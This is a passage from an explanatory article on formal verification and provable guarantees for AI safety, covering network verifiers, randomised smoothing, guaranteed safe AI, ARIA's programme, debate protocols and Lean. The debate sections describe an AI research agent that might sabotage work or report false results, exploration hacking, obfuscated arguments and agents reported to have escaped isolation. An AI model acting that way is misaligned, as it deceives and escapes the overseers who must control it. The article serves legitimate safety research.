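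Reluplex avoids working through most of the combinations. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that it lets the input and output of a ReLU unit temporarily violate the ReLU function, fixes these violations as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues reported that this handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Reluplex was still slow. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days per property, and some did not finish.

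### Propagating bounds

A faster approach pushes a range of inputs through the network and calculates a range that must contain every output. The simplest version, *interval propagation*, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit.

In the small network, x runs from 0 to 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2. The input to the second unit, x − 1, runs from −1 to 1, so that unit outputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest second output from the smallest first output gives 0 − 1 = −1, and subtracting the smallest second output from the largest first output gives 2 − 0 = 2. Interval propagation therefore returns −1 to 2, three times as wide as the true range, and fails to prove that y stays below 1.5. The value −1 would require x to be 0 for the first unit and 2 for the second. Interval propagation includes it because the method does not track that both units receive the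 same x.

The slack can grow with depth. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(2y) − ReLU(y). Since y is never negative, this equals y, and the true range is still 0 to 1. Interval propagation starts with the range −1 to 2 and returns −2 to 4. Each further layer of this kind doubles the computed range, so after ten such layers it runs from −1,024 to 2,048. A range that is too wide never leads to a false proof, but it often prevents the method from reaching a verdict. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason, though it adds that they work well in practice.

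Better methods track how each unit depends on the input. *Linear bound propagation* encloses each ReLU unit's output between two straight lines. For the second unit in the small network, whose output is 0 up to x = 1 and x − 1 after that, x/2 is a valid upper line and x − 1 a valid lower one. Subtracting the upper line from x shows that y is at least x/2, and so at least 0. Subtracting the lower line shows that y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1, which completes the exact range. If the lower line were 0, which is also valid, the upper limit on y would be x, which can be as large as 2. Because the choice of lines affects the result, some programs adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds.

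If the bounds are still too loose, the program can split the problem and bound each part separately, a method called *branch and bound*. For example, cutting the inputs from 1 to 2 into ten equal pieces narrows even the simple interval bounds to between 0.9 and 1.1 on each piece. For a picture with 3,072 values, halving every range once would create 2^3,072 pieces, so for larger ReLU networks programs tend to split the units into their two cases instead, as Reluplex does.

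Developers can also train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen supplied CIFAR-10 networks trained this way for the 2026 competition. With a permitted change of two brightness steps, one network classified 83.54% of test pictures correctly, and a verifier proved 66.04% both correct and robust. A wider version classified 85.37% correctly, but the verifier proved only 60.28% correct and robust, and left more than twice as many properties unsettled after 1,000 seconds. With a permitted change of eight steps, accuracy was about 57%. The small Inception network in Zhang and colleagues' experiments reached 89.05% without such a guarantee.

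### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to a picture many times, run the network on each noisy copy and return the most common answer. A slight change to the original picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. This argument does not require analysing the inside of the network.

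Suppose that at least a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, where p is above one half, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. The answer then stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, R is 0.64.

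The share p has to be estimated from a sample, so the certificate is probabilistic. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 1.9. A larger radius would require more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes pictures harder to classify.

The method only has to run the network, so it works on networks too large for the other methods of the time. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct on ImageNet for changes smaller than 0.5. A change of that size can move a single colour value by half its range, but spread evenly over a standard ImageNet picture, it moves each value by only a third of a brightness step. The certificate also covers the vote, not the original network, so users must run the network many times for each answer.

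Like local robustness, the certificate only shows that the answer stays the same. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by using Cohen and colleagues' procedure to certify regions around adversarial examples where the smoothed classifier always gives the same wrong answer.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In July 2026, thirteen programs attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the 24 sets of problems.

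| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controlled drone is stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence filter | about 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if every value changes by up to one brightness step | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small changes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
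| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and the whole picture | 18 of 18 |

The overall rate depends on which problems people submit. About a third of the winner's successes came from the tiny sentence filter, though without it the rate would still be 91%. Some organisers also removed easy cases from their sets. The vision transformer set, for example, left out pictures that a standard attack could break or a basic method could verify, so 61.5% understates how often the program would succeed on ordinary pictures.

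Size alone does not determine difficulty either. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG-16, the largest network, but struggled with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which probably keeps most units in one of their two cases. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, including multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input.

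The vision transformers in the competition, which are the relevant comparison for language models, had only two or three layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has 8 billion parameters, which is 58 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. GPT-3, from 2020, has over two million times as many as those transformers.

The usual property doesn't carry over neatly to text either, because a word has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. The sentence filter works around this by using a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. A box in the space of these lists encloses several paraphrases, and the verifier checks whether the filter treats every point in the box alike. It found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs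 cover only the filter, not the much larger model that produces the numbers.

Verification programs can have bugs. An entry called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner. The organisers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier may go undetected on that set. On other problems, they rejected ten of ACT's answers. They rejected 94 answers from the fourth-placed program, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers wrote with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months.

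These counts may miss errors, because a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another program finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs that others can check as a long-term goal. They also point out that many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round, so when a property only narrowly holds or fails, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network.

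### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods described so far treat a network as a list of operations and don't use any understanding of what it has learned to do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use that understanding in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Lawrence Chan, the critic of learning mechanics, also worked on the paper.

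Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and roughly 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They examined the weights and found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

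They then proved lower bounds on the model's average accuracy over all possible inputs. The longest proof checks all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one treats the attention and copying steps separately and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 262,144 combinations of these, and the proof assumes the worst case for everything it leaves out. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation of how the model works.

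| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding errors | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another sixteen times shorter, but its guaranteed accuracy is a further 25 points lower. The reduction in length from the first proof would be greater for longer inputs, because each additional number multiplies the work of trying every sequence by 64. Four numbers was the longest input for which Gross and colleagues could feasibly try every sequence.

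The loss of accuracy arises because the explanation accounts for most, but not all, of what the weights do, and the remainder looks like noise. Gross and colleagues did not know how the remainders from different parts of the model combine, so they had to assume the most harmful combination. The noise is small in practice, but the allowance for it grows with each component, as the slack does in interval propagation. They identify this as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models, and even the simplest language models have far more components than their model.

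Testing still measures accuracy better than this method does. If a model got 99.92% of 10,000 random sequences right, Hoeffding's inequality would put its true accuracy above 98.7% with 95% confidence, which is a higher figure than the 34-million-operation proof gives. The proofs are more useful for checking explanations of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them this way, because an explanation that misdescribes the network leads to a longer proof or a weaker bound. Such a check is useful because interpretability researchers often have only informal ways to judge whether they have understood a network.

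### Probability bounds for language models

Language models are too large for any of these proofs, so researchers have tried to bound the probability of a harmful reply. Nazeri and colleagues used a search to prove lower bounds on that probability for four requests, using Microsoft's Phi-4 and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

These lower limits are far below the upper limits from sampling. For one request, the search proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 1.3 in a million, while ordinary sampling put it below 10% with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 75,000 times the lower one. Across the four requests, the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. They were high because each experiment generated only about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 11 to 95 replies. More sampling would lower them, but only in inverse proportion to the number of replies.

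Each pair of limits also depends on the settings the developer uses to run the model. One is the *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Another is how many tokens the model can choose from, which the experiments restricted to the 10 or 20 most likely at each step. For one request, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the proven lower limit from 4 in 10^19 to 6 in 10 million. A developer who certified the model at one setting would have to repeat the work for another.

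The judge of harm is a larger assumption. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of three terms, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of them. A refusal that mentioned one of the terms would count as harmful, while dangerous instructions that avoided all three would not. Nazeri and colleagues also require that a reply, once harmful, stays harmful even if a warning or retraction follows. A better judge could replace the list, but the certified number would still be only the probability that the judge labels a reply harmful.

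Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of harmful replies instead of proving a limit on it. They sample from unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful replies more often, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply one time in ten and the original gives it one time in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000. This needs far fewer samples than testing the original directly. However, if the unsafe version rarely gives some harmful reply that the original does give, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the sample.

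All these figures concern fixed prompts, but users can write anything. *Lumos* (2025) certifies the probability of a safe answer when the prompt includes a randomly chosen *jailbreak*, a wording meant to get around a model's refusals. It sampled 50 jailbreaks for each of ten requests. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the certified probability of a safe answer was at least 54% on seven requests and at most 21% on the other three. Even the best result did not rule out an unsafe answer 21% of the time. These limits hold only for jailbreaks drawn at random from the same source, whereas an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

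## Guarantees that depend on stated assumptions

The proofs so far concern what a network outputs, but whether an output does harm depends on what happens next. The same instruction to a power station may be safe one day and cause a blackout on another. A proof about harm therefore needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the network's surroundings. Other theorists ask when a person can trust answers from an AI system far more capable than that person. Both kinds of work prove statements of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system is safe", and critics mostly attack the assumptions.

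### From verified programs to guaranteed safe AI

Traditional formal methods aim to show that a system M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that when the system reacts to its surroundings, engineers often add a description of the environment, E, and prove E, M ⊨ P instead. Writing E down makes their assumptions explicit. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, had already named environment modelling as one of five main challenges for verifying AI. The others were writing the specification, modelling the AI system, building software that can do the reasoning, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

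*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made the much bolder claim that provable safety was the only path to controlled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. It also claimed that physical, digital and social systems could all have precise formal models. Under its proposal, people would not need to understand an AI system, because they could require it to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

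In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen colleagues turned these ideas into a research agenda. The colleagues included Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia, Clark Barrett (who had helped develop Reluplex) and Christian Szegedy (who had helped discover adversarial examples). The paper defines a *guaranteed safe* AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

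Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it were built. The table paraphrases their levels, which do not correspond across columns.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | People judge whether the system is safe | Ad hoc tests |
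| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking human concepts to physical states | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
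| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, looking first where failures seem likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
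| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A world model needs only enough detail to express the specification. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller but probably not for the world economy, so AI would have to produce many of them. Because learned models often give wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping a range of models that fit the data, weighted by probability, instead of only the best one. For human behaviour, the model can list everything a person might do, and the proof has to cover all of it. A household robot with such a proof would be safe however its owner moved. But the robot can do less without breaking the specification when the model allows people to do more.

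A system can satisfy the specification completely, which removes the pressure to optimise further. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system may always find some way to increase its reward. Control engineers routinely write Level 3 specifications, such as "the drone stays inside this region", but a Level 7 specification would require a complete account of human values.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at Level 8 or above, which ordinary testing does not reach. The proof can come from an AI too complex for anyone to trust, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check the proof. Another option is to replace the network with an ordinary program that is easier to verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this among its research areas, though it notes that a physicist can usually program a method they have discovered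 for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their mother.

### A controller for a power grid

Suppose a neural network controls a bank of batteries that keeps a power grid close to 50 hertz. Let x be the deviation from 50. Every second, the batteries make a correction u, which depends on x, and changes in supply and demand add a disturbance d. In this very simplified world model, the deviation one second later is

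x′ = x + u + d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1

The specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the verifier uses bound propagation to prove that, for every x in this range, the network's correction is within 0.05 of −x/2. The size of the next deviation is then at most

|x|/2 + 0.05 + 0.1

If |x| is at most 0.5, this is at most 0.4. A grid that starts within the limits is therefore within them one second later and, by repeating the argument, forever. This holds even if an enemy chooses every disturbance, as long as none exceeds 0.1.

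The proof depends on assumptions that it does not establish. The equation holds only if the sensors are accurate and the batteries respond within a second. The limit on d is an assumption about power stations, customers and the weather. If a large plant fails and d reaches 0.3, the guaranteed limit rises to 0.6 and the proof no longer shows that the grid is safe. The specification covers only frequency, so a controller that could also disconnect customers might satisfy it by cutting off a hospital. Somebody also has to check that the network running the batteries is the one in the proof.

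Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how doubts about the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the chance of a disturbance above 0.1 is one in a billion in any second. The guaranteed probability is then about 99.99% for a day and 96.9% for a year. If the chance is one in ten million, the guaranteed probability falls to 99.1% for a day and 4.3% for a year. These are lower limits because the grid may well survive a larger disturbance.

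No theorem gives the value of ε, so engineers have to estimate it from measurements of the grid. By the 3/n formula for clean test results, showing from records alone that such disturbances are rarer than one in a billion would take about 3 billion seconds, or 95 years, without one. Engineers' confidence in the controller therefore still depends on data, but the proof replaces tests of the controller with measurements of the grid, which can also support proofs about any other controller.

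To limit the damage from a wrong model, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the surroundings for signs that the model has failed and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready to take over. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, which keeps n small.

### Modelling the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, only about 20% of the risk comes from software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to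 about 40%.

Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would verify whether the risk of harm from a DNA sequence is below a set limit. Dickson replies that precisely predicting a new virus's effects on people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

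A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that nobody had made the proposal it attacks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a list of pathogens instead of a simulated body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but the list would not cover the new viruses that worry Dickson.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, but a test on real equipment also exposes the system to effects nobody thought to model. For example, a trial may reveal that the grid's batteries take three seconds to respond, which a proof will miss if the model leaves out the delay. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if AI can carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must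 be possible. But a proof has to cover every possible plan, which is harder than finding the one working plan an attacker needs.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn world models with a measurable error and keep improving them during use. A measured error could help supply the ε in the grid example, but only for conditions similar to those of the measurement.

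### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, developers would still have to define which outcomes count as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do with it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use an easier-to-measure proxy that usually correlates with harm, but such proxies tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them.

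Learning the specification from people's choices is difficult because many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, and often no amount of data can show which set is correct.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that most approaches to AI safety have to define their goals at some point. As AI improves, it could also propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. The evidence so far is discouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that automatic translations from ordinary language into logic are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so proofs based on them can give false assurance.

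The survey also describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to complete the task safely. For example, if a verifier allows the withdrawal in a bank transfer but blocks the deposit, the customer's money is missing even though no unsafe action went through.

Narrow specifications avoid much of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a certain time. These are worth having, but people must still decide what counts as harm when they choose which narrow properties to prove.

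### Whether proofs will arrive in time

Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proofs. He is more doubtful that it will help with modelling and specification, where he says experts have already spent millions of hours. He thinks AI at the level of a human expert would only add more hours of the same work, and that help from superintelligence would come too late.

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers could train a near-expert prover on mathematics and computer science alone, so that it would know too little about the outside world to be dangerous. This addresses the worry about proofs but not the one about models. Their advice to build the easy parts first is a better answer, because a verified login system or kill switch is useful even if nobody ever verifies a general-purpose AI.

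Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks building only tools for this purpose, instead of generally capable AI, is uncompetitive. If he is right, developers who do so will fall behind, and the most capable systems will remain unverified.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has tried to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, published its original thesis in early 2024. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a *gatekeeper*, which lets an AI's output through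 only after verification. One strand would build the tools, another would develop AI that could use them, and a third would apply them.

In 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications for its second phase closed. In an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the tools.

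By May 2026, Nora Ammann was the programme director, and her new thesis was also less politically ambitious. She thought timely international agreement on a gatekeeper was less likely, and focused instead on making society more resilient. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* had suggested that proofs could help rivals cooperate, because anyone can check a proof without trusting its author. Dickson objected that, without continual inspections, a buyer could not tell whether a machine was the one the proof described. Ammann lists this among the problems that still need work.

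The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where verified software already has a track record and the need is urgent. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as the first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, which exposes them to attack.

Ammann plans to move on to physical systems, including power grids. For a realistic controller, it can be extremely hard to find a quantity that behaves as conveniently as |x| does in the example above, so she would train a neural network to serve as the *certificate*, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the property holds. Finding a certificate may take a great deal of computing, but checking it takes far less. She also expects that as AI does more of the proof work, people will need to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

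ARIA's programme, which runs until the end of 2027, has not settled whether guaranteed safe AI can work. Dalrymple's reason for dropping the machine-learning strand supports the view that AI will help with proofs sooner than sceptics thought. But the programme has started with software, where engineers can describe much of the environment exactly, and has left most of the hard modelling for later. The political setback also matters, because a gatekeeper provides no protection if developers can choose to bypass it.

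### Debate and the limits of the judge

A different family of theorems relies on human judgement instead of a formal definition of harm. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue about a question in short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gets the reward.

The case for debate uses an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class *NP* contains problems in which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, such as a completed sudoku. *PSPACE* contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. A judge with limited time who hears one adviser can settle problems in NP. If the judge instead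 hears two debaters who both play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

Board games show why a second debater helps. No short list of moves proves that White can force a win, because White needs an answer to every possible reply. But if one debater claims that White can win, the debaters can play the game out, and the judge only has to recognise who won. If the claim is true and the debater playing White plays perfectly, that debater wins whatever the other does.

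An argument can work the same way. Suppose a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. The full argument has a million basic claims, but if the critic picks the subclaim it considers false at each level, the judge checks only one basic claim.

In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues had agents compete to convince a classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the judge was a neural network rather than a person, and digits are much simpler than the questions people would need debate to answer.

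The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If the honest debater's power is limited, a dishonest opponent can hide a flaw among the million basic claims. The honest debater may then be unable to find the flaw, even if it knows that the conclusion is false. If it guesses at every level, it has only one chance in a million of reaching the flawed claim. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in experiments.

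Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by requiring the whole argument in writing. The honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements. But writing everything out takes a lot of work. An AI writing a program, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

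*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking arguments into parts but changes the roles. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's number is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't show where Bob is wrong, and he wins.

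They prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can always win. Against a dishonest Alice, Bob can win on average with computing power comparable to hers. A suitable argument must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not change the conclusion much.

For example, suppose each of 100 subclaims has a 1% chance of being false. If the conclusion requires all of them to be true, the chance that the argument fails can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how often the errors coincide. If it requires only a majority, the chance is at most 2%, however the errors are related. When every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects even a correct answer, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

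An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the error. Lean has checked one of the theorems in the 2023 paper, which greatly reduces the risk of a similar mistake there.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that the 2025 guarantee holds only on average and relies on a weaker form of equilibrium than earlier work. It offers a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

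The theorems about oversight model human judgement as an *oracle*, a source that answers every query in the protocol. They define the correct answer to the larger question as whatever follows from the oracle's answers. If people consistently misjudge some kind of simple claim, a debate can satisfy the theorem and still reach a false conclusion. The theorems take the oracle as given, just as the power-grid proof takes its world model as given.

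### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would have to show before relying on such a theorem. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game.
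- An agent that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim is necessary because the theorem, like a generalisation bound, limits only average error. If one answer in a hundred is dishonest, the company may tolerate a few wasted experiments, but not one answer that lets the agent escape. Buhl and colleagues therefore put the research agent in an offline data centre, let it run for perhaps 12 hours on a question, and then reset everything. This keeps the stakes low only if the isolation works. OpenAI's agents, which also started without permitted internet access, got out in July 2026.

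The claim about training assumes that the model does not engage in *exploration hacking*, which nobody can yet establish. A model does this when it avoids trying certain winning strategies, such as counterarguments it conceals from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect exploration hacking, two of which draw on heuristic arguments and singular learning theory, but they acknowledge that none yet gives a robust guarantee.

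They also assume that obfuscated arguments do not win. The prover-estimator theorem supports this, but the protocol is useful only if enough real research questions have stable arguments, which is an empirical question. Another assumption is that human judgements, or an AI's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, such as a text the judges could not read. Buhl and colleagues report that this benefit had not carried over to cases with little or no difference in information, which are closer to the position of a person judging a more intelligent system. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis. The sketch still helps researchers separate what a theorem could establish from what they would have to measure.

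### Money for theory

Buhl, Pfau and Irving did this work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

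This is good evidence that many researchers want to work on alignment and that governments and companies will pay them. It is weaker evidence of a return to proof, because the grants cover economics and cognitive science as well as mathematics and learning theory. The institute highlights three projects. The first is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language. The second applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI. The third studies a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which is closer to average-case theory than to formal verification.

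The UK AI Security Institute at first said that applications for another round would open in the summer. On a later page, *The Alignment Project*, it says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

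## Machine-checked proofs written by AI

When ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand of its programme in 2025, Dalrymple expected other developers to build AI that could write proofs anyway, and they did so within a year. Formal proof had long been reliable but slow, because a person had to spell out every step for a computer. Language models can now write most of those steps.

### What a proof assistant checks

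Proof assistants such as Lean treat a proof as a kind of program, an idea that The Indian Express traces to a link between logic and computing called the Curry–Howard correspondence. Suppose somebody has a proof that a number is even and greater than 10, and wants to prove that it is greater than 10 and even. In words, the proof has two lines:

1. Split the existing proof into a proof of "even" and a proof of "greater than 10".
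2. Join them again, with the proof of "greater than 10" in front.

By the rule for "and", a proof of "A and B" is a proof of A followed by a proof of B. The *kernel*, a small program inside the proof assistant, checks every line against rules like this one. If line 2 had kept the original order, the kernel would have found a proof of "even" where the rule requires a proof of "greater than 10", and rejected it. If the kernel is correct, it won't accept a false theorem, even if the rest of the software has bugs or the proof's author makes mistakes.

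Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If there are 20 plausible moves at each step and the proof takes 50 steps, there are about 10^65 sequences to try, but the kernel only has to check 50 steps. Language models help by guessing which moves are promising. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that these guesses need not be trustworthy, because the kernel's verdict doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. Developers can also use that verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning.

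The kernel is much harder to exploit than most graders, but it can still have bugs. In July 2026, Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Ramana Kumar had used the bug, with AI assistance, to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum user quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that the developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Agreement between two checkers is therefore weaker evidence that a proof is correct when a capable adversary wrote it.

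### The price of proof before AI

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Such a kernel controls other programs' access to memory and hardware, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code match a formal specification. Designing and writing the code took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 11 of those 20 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into reusable tools and methods. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of code. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof work found another 144.

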